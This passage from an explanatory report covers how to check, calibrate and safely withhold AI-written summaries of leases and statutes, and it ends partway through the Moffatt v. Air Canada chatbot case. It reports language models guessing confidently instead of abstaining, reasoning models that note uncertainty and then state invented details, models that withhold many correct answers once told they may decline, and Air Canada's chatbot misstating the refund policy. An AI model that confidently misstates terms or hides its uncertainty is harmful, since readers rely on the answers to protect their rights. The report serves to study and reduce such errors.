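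Another method is to generate several answers and count how many agree. This can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. In repeated tests by Zhang and colleagues, 8% to 20% of unanimous answers were wrong, depending on the model.

A separate checker can also score each claim against the text. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that small entailment models scored claims at least as well as larger language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation. Similarity scores are a worse choice for law. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) score a claim by how closely it resembles a relevant passage. Their method would give a very high score to a sentence with "may" in place of "must", because such a sentence resembles its source almost perfectly, as Baral's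 edited statutes showed.

### Calibration, ranking and coverage

A score is perfectly calibrated if exactly 70% of all claims with a score of 0.7 are right, and likewise for every other value. Expected calibration error measures the departure from this, with zero being the best possible result. To calculate it, *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) sorts answers into ten bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it.

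AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking instead. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct claim scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

Suppose a lease summary makes ten claims, of which eight are right. Checker A gives every claim a score of 0.8. Its calibration error is zero, because 80% of the claims are right, but its AUROC is 0.5 and it doesn't help find the two wrong claims. Checker B gives the right claims 0.6 and the wrong ones 0.4. Its calibration error is 0.40, which is very poor, but its AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 0.5 separates all the right claims from the wrong ones.

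Most real checkers fall somewhere in between. Say that checker C ranks the ten claims from highest to lowest score, and the wrong ones come sixth and tenth. Of the 16 possible pairs of a right and a wrong claim, 13 are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 0.81. The developer can then choose how far down the list to go:

| Claims released | Coverage | Wrong claims released | Error rate among released claims |
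|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 6 | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 9 | 90% | 1 | 11% |
| 10 | 100% | 2 | 20% |

Plotting the error rate against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. If the developer tolerates no wrong claims, she has to stop at five and withhold three correct ones.

In practice, a model can also be well calibrated but weaker at ranking. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, used two methods to train a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to choose among court holdings or abstain. The two versions had almost the same calibration error, 0.025 and 0.023, but their AUROC for separating questions with a right answer from those without one was 0.777 and 0.889.

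Confidence scores can also be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for one type of claim. *LegalHalluLens* tested four models on extracting clauses from 510 commercial contracts and marked the results strictly. GPT-5.2 got the content wrong in 52% of the clauses it correctly detected. The rate was 65% for clauses about rights and duties and 30% for those about dates. A confidence score of 48% for every clause would be well calibrated overall but too high for clauses about rights and duties, of which only 35% were right. Developers should therefore measure calibration separately for each type of claim, especially those where errors could harm the reader most.

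### Testing models when the right answer is missing

Demir's main experiment tested whether models abstain when the legal authority they need is unavailable. It used CaseHOLD, a dataset built from US court opinions. When a court cites an earlier case, it often adds a short note saying what that case held. Each CaseHOLD item gives an excerpt with this note removed and five candidate holdings, one of which is the original.

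Demir added a sixth option, that none of the listed holdings was correct. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, which made the sixth option the right answer. Demir tested four decision models, which return a probability for each option, and six generative models, which returned only their choice.

| Model | Type | Picked a holding when none was right | Abstained when the right holding was there |
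|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Decision | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider | Decision | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 60.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Generative | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small | Generative | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 81.1% | 2.6% |
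| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 85.6% | 2.1% |

The generative models rarely abstained, which Demir attributes to training and grading that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Jev made the fewest wrong picks but abstained on about one in four items it could have answered.

When an item had no right answer, pplx-decider still picked a holding more than half the time. Its ordinary accuracy would not have predicted this. On the original test, where the right holding is always present, it scored 88.1%, while Gemini scored 88.2% at about 55 times the cost.

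pplx-decider's problem was mostly its default threshold. Its AUROC for detecting a missing holding was 0.887, the best of the four decision models. If a developer lowers the probability of "none" at which the model abstains until it wrongly abstains as often as Gemini does, it detects 57.7% of the items without a correct holding, close to Gemini's 62.2%.

A generative model that returns only its choice can't be adjusted this way. In a pilot with 1,000 items, Demir asked GPT-6 Luna to state its confidence as well. In 60% of the items with no correct holding, the model still picked one, with an average stated confidence of 0.91. Abstaining when the stated confidence was below 0.90 reduced the wrong picks considerably, but a developer would need labelled examples to find that threshold.

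Demir accepted Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider gave the same one, and sent the other items to a person. On the 3,720 items kept for this test, wrong citations fell from 18.4% with one model to 9.4% with two. Unnecessary reviews, in which a person had to look at an item although the right holding was present, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The share of correct outcomes fell slightly, from 78.5% to 78.0%. The reviewer would have to look at more than 12.7% of the items, because the study counts a flagged item as correct if the right holding was missing. For most pairs of models, reducing wrong citations to about 2% meant sending more than half of the items to a person.

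Most of the generative models were their makers' smaller, cheaper ones, and they ran on low reasoning settings with a single prompt, so these rates may be too pessimistic for the strongest models. The models had probably seen many of the opinions in training, but memorization does not explain the results, since replacing the case names and citations with fictitious ones lowered accuracy by only 0.5 to 5.7 points.

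### From court holdings to leases and statutes

A model can also pick the nearest option when it summarizes. Suppose a tenant asks for a summary of her right to sublet, and the lease has no term on subletting. The lease may well have a clause on assignment, which means transferring the whole lease to someone else. A model that picks the closest match will present that rule as the answer. A checker should label that claim neutral. The developer can test the system as Demir did, by deleting the relevant clause from some leases and counting how often the system still answers.

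Demir's error rates are less useful for predicting how a lease checker will perform. In CaseHOLD, the model gets an excerpt from a later opinion but not the earlier case it cites, so it has to infer what that case held. A lease checker has the lease itself. In PARCEL, where models had the whole decision, they accepted unsupported claims much less often.

A model that is cautious on one task may not be cautious on another. Jev was the most cautious of the decision models on holdings, but on non-disclosure agreements it was much worse than Claude Sonnet 5 at recognising claims that the agreement did not settle.

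The proportion of bad items also matters. Almost a third of Demir's items had no correct holding, while perhaps 5% of the claims in a lease summary are unsupported. With Jev's error rates on holdings, a checker given 100 such claims would catch three or four of the five unsupported ones and wrongly flag about 25 of the other 95, so about seven in eight of its flags would be false alarms. The threshold will need resetting when the mix of claims changes.

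Choosing a holding also has no equivalent of omission, which high confidence in every sentence of a summary cannot rule out.

### How conformal methods set a threshold

Conformal methods use labelled examples to choose a threshold that comes with a provable bound on errors. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, adapted them to text written by language models. For lease summaries, their method would work as follows:

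1. The developer collects a calibration set of, say, 99 leases like those her system will handle, and has the model summarise each one.
2. Software splits the summaries into claims, and lawyers label each claim as supported by its lease or not.
3. A scorer gives every claim a confidence score without seeing the labels.
4. For each lease, the developer finds the lowest threshold that would remove every unsupported claim. If the highest-scoring unsupported claim has 0.74, the threshold is just above 0.74.
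5. She sorts the 99 thresholds from lowest to highest and, for a 95% target, takes the 95th.
6. When a new lease arrives, the system drops every claim that scores below this threshold and releases the rest.

The chance that all the remaining claims are supported is then at least 95%. This is because, if the new lease resembles the other 99, the threshold it would need is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. In general, with n examples and a permitted failure rate α, the developer takes the threshold in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With fewer than 19 examples, that position doesn't exist for a 95% target, and the system has to drop every claim.

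The 95% target means that 95% of summaries contain no unsupported claim, which is much stricter than having 95% of claims supported.

The bound holds for any scorer, even one that assigns scores at random. A poor scorer forces a higher threshold, which removes more correct claims along with the wrong ones. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) explains that how much of the summary remains depends on how well the scores separate correct claims from wrong ones and on how many wrong claims the model wrote.

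Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets, and labelled the claims themselves because they had found many errors in crowd workers' labels. For short biographies, the share of answers with no false claim rose from less than a third to about 80%, but the method removed roughly half the claims. The results met the targets on average but varied between random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. A developer with only a few dozen labelled leases could therefore fall well below her target.

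The method can only delete claims. If the claim about the three months' rent charge in clause 14 gets a low score, the filter removes it even though it is true and important, and the guarantee still holds. The check for omissions should therefore run after the filter.

### What the bound counts as an error

A guarantee of "at most 5% errors" can mean quite different things. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues apply a related method, conformal risk control, to whole answers. The model answers a question several times, the score is the number of answers that match, and the system abstains if the score is below a calibrated threshold. Their guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those on which the system abstains.

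Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models*, bound the share of wrong answers among those the system gives. Suppose a system receives 100 questions, answers ten and gets three wrong. Its error rate is 3% by Abbasi-Yadkori's measure and 30% by Lee's, which is the relevant figure for someone who has just received an answer.

Lee and colleagues count an answer as correct if it entails the reference answer, so an answer that adds an invented term to a correct one would pass. For a legal summary, the test has to check whether the lease entails the summary.

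The conformal filter for claims has a similar loophole, because an empty summary contains no unsupported claims and so counts as a success. Rehman and Yeh tested the filter on GPT-4o-mini's answers to questions that can require several searches, with a target success rate of 95%. On two sets of questions, the filtered answers met the target, at 97.2% and 96.4%. But only 10.8% and 9.7% of the answers had any content left, and just 78% and 72% of those were fully supported. On a third set, about half of the answers kept some content, and 95% of those were fully supported. Each set had only 60 questions, and the study used an old model and a similarity score, so a better scorer would probably keep more content. A developer should still ask for the error rate among non-empty summaries before relying on a guarantee.

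The closest work to legal summaries is again medical. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) flags sentences for a clinician to check instead of deleting them. One part of the system limits the chance that a summary contains an unsupported sentence with no flag. Another limits the average share of important omissions that go unflagged. This second part scores each source sentence for importance and for how likely the summary is to have missed it, and flags the sentences that pass both thresholds. The developer has to set the two thresholds together, because adding a second threshold after calibrating the first can leave real omissions unflagged and break the limit.

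With the permitted failure rate set at 15%, both parts of the system met their targets on average on five sets of documents. The system flagged 8% to 24% of summary sentences. For omissions, it flagged about 26% to 29% of the source on the two sets with the shortest documents, but 62% to 72% on the other three. In a small trial with 75 reviews, clinicians' own detection of omissions rose from 50.4% to 60.3% when they used the system, and their reviews took no longer. Detection reached 79.0% when the system's flags were also counted. A clinician may welcome this help, but a tool that highlights two thirds of a long lease may save a tenant little reading.

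Bedi and colleagues also had datasets with human-written summaries, which helped a model decide which sentences were important. A developer of lease summaries would lack this advantage because few leases come with such a summary.

### When new texts differ from the calibration set

All these bounds assume exchangeability, which roughly means that a new document could just as well have been in the calibration set. If the new documents differ systematically from that set, the reported guarantee stays at 95%, but the true rate can be much lower.

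Chen and colleagues deliberately violated the assumption by setting thresholds with claims written by GPT-4 and applying them to other models' output. The share of fully correct outputs could then fall below the target, especially at high targets and on mathematics. A developer who replaces her summarising model may therefore lose the guarantee even if the leases stay the same. In another test, they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, and the share of correct outputs dropped sharply. Adding enough such claims to the calibration set brought the share back to the target, but many more outputs were empty.

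Those tests varied the model and the errors but not the kind of contract. The same reasoning applies, though, to a threshold set on non-disclosure agreements and then used on leases. Non-disclosure agreements are mostly about who may use or keep information, while leases have break rights, deposits and rent reviews, often with conditions in distant clauses. Suppose that unsupported claims about non-disclosure agreements seldom score above 0.80, and the developer sets the threshold at 0.82. A sentence summarising a lease might score 0.90 even if it omits the rent proviso from clause 9, because it still matches most of the clause. The system would release it, and nothing in its output would show that the guarantee no longer applied.

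An amendment to a statute can lead to a wrong summary in two ways. If the system still has the old version, a summary can be faithful to that text and meet the guarantee but misstate the current law. If the system has the new version, the summarising model may still repeat the old rule from its training, and a checker trained on the same outdated law may give that claim a high score. A calibration set built before the amendment would contain no errors of this kind, so the threshold would not account for them.

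The usual remedy is to recalibrate on recent, local examples, as Bedi and colleagues recommend for each new setting. For a statute, that means new labels after each significant amendment.

Even with a perfectly matched calibration set, the guarantee holds only on average. According to *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026), easy prompts can get more protection than the target while hard ones get less. For example, if 90% of leases are ordinary and 99% of their summaries are free of unsupported claims, the system meets a 95% target even if only 59% of the summaries of unusual leases are. An exact guarantee for each case is impossible with a finite set of examples without strong assumptions. Separate thresholds for residential and commercial leases would help, but each group needs its own labelled examples, and a developer can't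 set up a group for an unusual term she has never seen.

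## How a system declines and what it can give instead

When a check fails or a confidence score falls below the threshold, the system has to withhold the sentence and give the tenant something else. It can't leave this to the language model, because models rarely decline to answer unless a developer makes them.

### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They trace such behaviour largely to the way developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so a model scores best by guessing whenever it is unsure.

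Suppose two models can each correctly answer 70 of 100 questions. Model A responds "I don't know" to the other 30, while model B guesses and gets 6 of them right. Model B scores 76 to model A's 70, despite giving 24 wrong answers. Developers use such scores to choose training data and methods and to decide which models to release, so the scoring favours guessing in each of these decisions.

The paper also explains why models make errors before any such scoring. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has finished only its first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This matters less for a lease, because the tenant supplies the text and the model can read it. But the scoring problem still applies. For example, the usual word-overlap score for BillSum gives no credit for leaving out a doubtful sentence.

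*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up article in *Nature*, proposes and tests a remedy in which each test question states the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and an abstention earns 0, a model with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − L(1 − p) from answering. Answering therefore beats abstaining only if p is greater than L/(1 + L), which is 75% for a penalty of 3 points and 90% for a penalty of 9.

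One experiment tested four leading models from late 2025 on 4,326 short factual questions, with and without a stated penalty for wrong answers. It also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answered twice and abstained if the two answers were inconsistent. With no stated penalty, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have dropped it. With a stated penalty of 1, the safeguard raised all four models' scores.

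But stating the penalty did not make the models cautious enough. Without the safeguard, Kalai and colleagues found that all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have beaten them. They also acknowledge that real users rarely state how sure they want a model to be.

According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Tests of how often models actually abstain are less encouraging.

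### How often models decline

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. Some of these questions lack a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight when the question asks for its dose at 5 mg per kilogram. Others rest on a false premise, are unclear, or ask about something that may have changed since the model was trained. The benchmark counted a response as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty or pointed out the problem, even if it also answered part of the question.

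The models' success at abstaining ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unanswerable questions to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Larger models did hardly better than small ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made two models more accurate but reduced their abstention by 24% on average. Their reasoning often mentioned the uncertainty, but their final answers did not reflect it or relied on invented details. Describing when to abstain in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) helped and caused few needless abstentions.

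These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. The categories are still useful because missing details, unclear questions and outdated information are all common when people ask about leases and statutes.

*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on questions closer to law. The 11 models, including ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude 4.5 Haiku, answered questions about UK public services such as benefits, tax and immigration. A language model had written the questions and reference answers from pages on gov.uk. The models declined to answer 0% to 1.37% of the questions, or 0% to 1.58% when the prompt included three worked examples. The program that detected abstentions wrongly flagged about 0.67% of ordinary answers, so most of these rates are hard to distinguish from zero. The program did not count an answer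 with a disclaimer or advice to consult an expert as an abstention.

Every question had an answer on gov.uk, so a model that could answer them all correctly would have had no reason to decline, but the models could not. On a factuality score from 0 to 1, ChatGPT 5.2's median was 0.96 and its average was 0.81, so a minority of its answers scored very badly. Some of those answers may have been better than their scores suggest, because the score treats a true statement as unsupported if the short reference answer omits it. The models also included a lot of extra information, which gave them more chances to be wrong. Claude 4.5 Haiku made about 17 more claims per answer than the reference did.

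### Stating payoffs in the prompt

A developer can tell the model what a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention are each worth. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li et al., 2026) introduces the idea with a legal example. An injured person asks how long she has to file a claim. A friend who has just filed one in the same court may reasonably answer, but a friend who knows the law only from television should say that he doesn't know.

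In their prompt, the researchers offered the model 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for an abstention. They also asked it to state its confidence and gave it five short principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. After each abstention, they made the model give its best guess, which showed how many right answers it had withheld. The table shows the results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many of them about obscure subjects.

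| Method | Coverage | Wrong answers among those given | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 97% | 53% | 1% |
| Permission to say "I don't know" | 29% | 22% | 53% |
| I-CALM prompt | 56% | 36% | 19% |
| Cutoff on stated confidence | 56% | 32% | 18% |

Simply telling GPT-5 mini that it could say "I don't know" made it withhold more than half of its right answers. A small Llama model given the same permission declined almost every question. The I-CALM prompt was more selective, but for GPT-5 mini, accepting only answers above a stated-confidence cutoff worked slightly better at the same coverage. The I-CALM prompt did better than the cutoff for the Llama model and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

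The models did not abstain as often as the payoffs warranted. When Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100, answering made sense only above 99.4% confidence. GPT-5 mini still answered 69% of the questions, and about 42% of its answers were wrong, the same share as before. When they raised the reward for abstaining to 40 points and kept the reward for a right answer at 1, the best strategy was never to answer, but the model still gave about two thirds of its right answers.

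Payoffs in a prompt can therefore make a model more cautious, but they don't set a dependable threshold. A developer who wants a particular error rate still needs a calibrated cutoff. She also needs to test the prompt on summaries, since these experiments used short questions that the models answered from memory.

### Asking the model to check the input

Models sometimes overlook a problem in the input because their only task is to produce an answer. In *Solving Versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) gave six models a US tax statute and a description of a taxpayer, and asked how much tax was due. The models could return an amount or report that the facts did not settle it. In one case, Alice, who was married to Bob and filed separately, earned $39,212 in 2017 and owed $6,621. Sadowski and Chudziak then removed a necessary number from some cases and added a contradictory sentence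 to others, such as "Alice and Bob file jointly in 2017".

When a number was missing, the models declined in 27% to 92% of cases and almost never gave the original answer. When an added sentence created a contradiction, the four most accurate models declined in at most 15% of cases and gave the original answer in 63% to 76%, as if the added sentence were not there. In one contradiction case, GPT-5 mini still returned $6,621 for Alice.

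The researchers then asked the same models, in a separate call, only whether the facts were sufficient and consistent. The four most accurate models spotted 75% to 83% of the contradictions. Withholding the answer whenever this second call reported a contradiction raised abstention on contradictory cases to between 70% and 83% across all six models, and lowered accuracy on ordinary cases by 0 to 5.1 percentage points. Solving each case three times and abstaining when the answers differed would have caught only 11% to 35% of contradictions for the four most accurate models, although some of them ran at a setting that makes repeated answers nearly identical.

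The gate was designed to ignore reports of missing facts. On ordinary cases, the second call reported a missing fact 80% of the time, because the descriptions left out details that a strict reader could ask for, such as the taxpayer's age. Acting on those reports would have blocked most of the correct answers. A system that checks whether "anything is missing" from a lease could have the same problem.

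The check was also weaker where a contradiction depended on a legal test. The four most accurate models found at least 95% of conflicts over filing status but only 30% to 59% of those over the number of dependants. A description that says Alice has a child but "no dependants" may be consistent, because a child counts as a dependant only under certain conditions.

These contradictions were all in the taxpayer's facts, but a legal text such as a lease can also contradict itself. Clause 9 might require six months' notice while a schedule says three. A model summarizing the lease may simply pick one. The system could use a separate model call to check whether the lease gives more than one notice period. This is a narrower task than searching for any discrepancy, which the models in *CLAUSE* did badly.

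### Training a model to decline

Developers can also train models to abstain. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that gives a model some reward for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) introduces LegalRewardBench, a set of 1,220 pairs of answers for training and testing reward models. A reward model scores answers, and developers can use the scores to train another model. The researchers gave four language models 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, with ten passages for each question. Sometimes the passage containing the answer was missing, and then the better answer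 in a pair was the one that declined. An AI judge labelled the answers.

Before training, Ministral-8B, a small open model, ranked the better answer higher in 59.3% of the test pairs (chance is 50%). Training on the legal pairs and a set of general ones raised this by only 6.7 percentage points. When the researchers rewrote answers in the legal training pairs to make their lengths more similar, the gain was 25.6 points.

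Length mattered because an answer that declines is usually short, while a complete legal answer is often long. The training method adds up the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens, which are negative, so longer answers tend to get lower totals regardless of content. A model can then learn to prefer answers of a certain length rather than answers the text supports. For the invented lease, a preference for short answers would favour "You can leave after two years if you give six months' notice" over the longer, faithful version.

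The training carried over unevenly to US law. Ministral's accuracy rose by 16.2 points on questions about housing statutes but by only 4.3 points on bar exam questions, a gain within the margin of error. Before training, it had chosen "yes" for almost every housing question, so much of the gain there came from learning to choose "no". Two Qwen models gained at most 2.6 points on either test. Franzone and colleagues measured only which of two answers a model prefers, so a developer would still have to test whether the trained model declines when it should in a written summary.

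### When to withhold a paraphrase

Prompts and training make abstention more likely, but the software around the model should make the final decision. Five conditions are good reasons to withhold a paraphrase.

| Trigger | Example from the lease | How the system can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| A check fails, or checks conflict | The summary says "after two years", but clause 9 says "on the second anniversary" | The checker labels the claim neutral or contradicted, or two checkers disagree |
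| Referenced text is missing | The upload has no definition of "Commencement Date" | Software lists defined terms and cross-references and searches for each one |
| The clause has two defensible readings | Clause 9 does not say when "all Rent due" must have been paid | Answers change when the system rewords the question, or a lawyer has listed the clause as ambiguous |
| The version is out of date | A later agreement changed the notice period | The system checks amendment records for a statute, or asks the tenant about a lease |
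| The answer depends on the reader's facts | The tenant asks whether she can leave, and the lease can't show whether she has paid her rent | The question is about her own position, and the clause contains a condition that the document can't settle |

The system can look for missing text and later versions before the model writes anything. For a statute, it should also check whether the section is in force and applies in the reader's part of the country. The model is unreliable at judging whether its information is current. On one set of AbstentionBench questions, whose answers had changed since the models were trained, the models that were more accurate in general tended to abstain less.

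When a sentence fails a check, one rewrite is reasonable, especially if the checker has identified the error, but after that the system should use a fallback. Each further attempt gives a wrong claim another chance to pass. If the checker misses 10% of wrong claims, the misses are independent, and the model repeats the same mistake in new words each time, the chance that a wrong version passes within three attempts is 27% (1 − 0.9³).

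When the answer depends on the reader's facts, the system should decline more narrowly. It can still explain that a tenant may leave only if she has paid all the rent due, and it only has to withhold the conclusion that this particular tenant may leave.

### What to give instead

The most informative fallback is a summary in which quotations replace only the claims that failed. To do this, the system needs a record of which sentence made each claim and which clause the claim came from. The safest way to keep the quotations exact is to have the model return only a clause number and have ordinary software copy the words from the stored document. If the model supplies the words itself, the software should search the document for the same string and print quotation marks only if it finds a match.

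The search can ignore differences in line breaks and in the style of quotation marks, but not in words or numbers. An approximate match is not enough, because Clause 9 has 33 words and a version with "two months" in place of "six months" would still match 97% of them. If the lease is a scan, an exact match shows only that the quotation agrees with the text the software extracted, which may have an 8 where the lease has a 3. Showing an image of the original clause beside the text lets the tenant compare them.

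An exact quotation can still mislead if it leaves out something important. A system could quote clause 9 up to "six months' written notice", drop the proviso about rent, and still pass the string match. The system should quote whole sentences, with no gaps, and include any proviso or exception printed as a separate paragraph. Even clause 9 in full doesn't mention the charge in clause 14, so the check for omissions has to cover quotations too.

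If several claims about a clause fail, the system can show the full clause with its definitions. It has to find where the clause begins and ends, look up each defined term and follow the cross-references. Definitions often rely on other definitions, so a single clause can bring in several pages. The lookup can also go wrong, for example if a schedule defines "Rent" differently from the main lease.

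When a clause is ambiguous, the system should give both readings side by side. It can check each one by testing whether the reading follows from the clause and the assumption behind that reading. For one reading of clause 9, the assumption is that the rent must be paid by the day of notice. Passing this check doesn't show that a court would take the assumption seriously. The system may still give a far-fetched reading equal weight or present a question as open when a court has already settled it. It may also miss a third reading, such as one that requires the tenant to be up to date on rent every day between the notice and the end of the lease.

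If the reader knows the missing information, the system can ask her for it. It has to identify the fact that would settle the answer and ask about it in words she will understand. "Have you paid all Rent due?" is a poor question if the lease defines "Rent" to include the service charge, because she may think only of her monthly payment. Her reply may also conflict with something she said earlier. The models in the tax study usually calculated an answer despite such conflicts, so the system should run a separate consistency check on her replies. Its answer also comes closer to legal advice as it collects more facts about her.

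Referring the tenant to a person gives her no immediate explanation, but it may get her a better one later. The system needs an up-to-date list of advisers who cover her area and type of problem. It should pass on the clause, her question and the reason for the referral, so that she doesn't have to start again. A referral fails if nobody is available before her deadline, so the referral should mention any notice period or time limit that passed the check. Adding "consult a lawyer" to a doubtful paraphrase is not a referral in this sense, because the tenant still receives the paraphrase.

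The least informative fallback is a refusal with a reason. The reason should come from the software's record of what went wrong, such as "Schedule 2 is missing from the file". If the language model writes the reason itself, it may invent one. "Your lease has no break clause, so there is nothing to summarise" looks like a refusal but makes a claim about the lease, which the checker should test like any other claim. A vague refusal such as "This request is too complex" gives the tenant no way to fix the problem, and she may turn to another chatbot that answers without checking.

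This order does not mean a system should always try quotation first. Quoting a repealed section in full is worse than refusing and linking to the current version. If a page is missing, the system should usually ask for it.

### The lease under three fallbacks

Suppose clause 1 of the lease gives the Commencement Date as 1 March 2025. The tenant asks when she can get out, and the checker rejects the sentence "You can leave after two years if you give six months' notice". With quotation as the fallback, she could receive this:

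> Clause 9 sets out when you can end the lease early: "The Tenant may terminate this Lease on the second anniversary of the Commencement Date by giving the Landlord not less than six months' written notice, provided that all Rent due has been paid." Clause 1 gives the Commencement Date as 1 March 2025. If you end the lease this way, you must pay the landlord a sum equal to three months' rent (clause 14).

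The sentence about clause 14 stays in plain words because it passed the check. The system could also work out that the second anniversary is 1 March 2027, but that would be a new claim and need its own check.

If she asks whether an old rent debt matters, the ambiguity in clause 9 becomes important, and the system can show both readings:

> Clause 9 applies only if "all Rent due has been paid", but it does not specify a date. The date could be the day you give notice or the day the lease ends. If you have paid all Rent due as of each of those days, you meet the condition on either reading.

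The last sentence is useful because it gives her a way to meet the condition without the system having to choose a reading.

Now suppose her upload doesn't include the page with clause 1. The system can't give the date, so it asks for the missing page:

> When you can end the lease depends on the "Commencement Date", which the file you uploaded does not give. Could you upload the page with the definitions, which is often near the front? Clause 9 requires at least six months' written notice, so the deadline for giving notice may be well before the date you want to leave.

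This reply includes the notice period because it passed the check and because the tenant could lose her right to leave if she took too long to find the page.

### Measuring how well a system declines

An abstention rate alone can't show whether a system declines at the right times. A chatbot that declines one question in ten may be withholding mostly errors or mostly good answers. Zong and colleagues required the model to reveal the answer it would have given, and developers can adapt this method to summaries. The developer logs each withheld sentence, and lawyers check a random sample of these along with a sample of the released ones.

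Suppose a system drafts 1,000 sentences and withholds 150, and the lawyers estimate from samples that 60 of the withheld sentences and 10 of the released ones were wrong. The system then caught 60 of 70 errors, and about 1.2% of the released sentences were wrong. The other 90 withheld sentences were false abstentions, so the system withheld nearly 10% of the 930 faithful ones. These figures do not cover omissions.

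Public bodies could publish the same figures for their own chatbots. Majithia and colleagues cite research by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology into the requirements for GOV.UK Chat, a potential government chatbot. Such a service, or a court's self-help assistant, could also usefully record what happened after each fallback, such as how many people uploaded the missing page and how many reached an adviser before their deadline.

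## The costs of a wrong summary and of no summary

A tenant may miss the only date on which she can leave if the summary of her break clause is wrong, and she may never find out that there is such a date if she receives no summary. How much she loses in either case depends partly on the law, which gives a few summaries legal force and sometimes makes whoever supplied a wrong one pay for the harm.

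### When a summary has legal force

Most summaries have no legal force. The US Supreme Court publishes a short summary, called a syllabus, before each opinion, with a notice that the syllabus is not part of the opinion. The notice cites *United States v. Detroit Timber & Lumber Company* (1906), in which one side had relied on the summary of an earlier ruling. The Court answered that such a summary gives only the reporter's understanding of a decision, and that here the reporter had misread how far the decision went.

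The Court took a similar view of pension summaries in *CIGNA Corporation v. Amara* (2011). US law requires employers to give their staff a plain summary of any pension plan, and employees of the insurer CIGNA complained that its descriptions of a new plan had misled them. The Court held that these summaries tell people about the plan but are not terms of the plan. The employees could still ask for other remedies, such as compensation or a correction of the plan. One of the Court's reasons was that if every summary were binding, the people who write them might use legal language to protect themselves, and staff would lose the plain explanation.

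European telecoms law, by contrast, makes the summary an integral part of the contract. Under Article 102 of the European Electronic Communications Code, a broadband or mobile provider has to give consumers a short summary, on a standard template, before they sign. It covers matters such as the price, the length of the contract and how to end it, and the provider cannot alter it unless both sides expressly agree. The provider can accept the risk of being bound by the summary because it wrote the contract and the template requires only a few facts.

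Article 11 of the EU Prospectus Regulation falls between these two positions. A company that offers shares or bonds to the public usually has to publish a prospectus with a summary. Nobody is liable on the basis of the summary alone unless, read together with the rest of the prospectus, it is misleading, inaccurate or inconsistent, or lacks key information that investors need. These exceptions are close to the two conditions for a faithful summary, support and completeness, and the one-sentence summary of the invented lease would meet neither.

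No comparable rule covers a summary that a tenant gets by pasting her lease into a chatbot. The lease binds her even if the summary is wrong, so if she loses money by relying on it, her only possible claim is under the general law on misleading or careless statements.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known case of a chatbot misstating its owner's terms involved a few hundred Canadian dollars. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline offers reduced fares to people travelling because of a death in the family. Its chatbot replied that a customer who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the date on the ticket. But the words "bereavement fares" in the same reply linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not accept requests after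 the journey.

Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for $794.98 and, five days later, a return ticket for $845.38. An Air Canada employee had said by phone that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way, and there was no evidence that the employee mentioned when to apply. Moffatt applied on 17 November. In February an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. The two sides could not agree on a refund.

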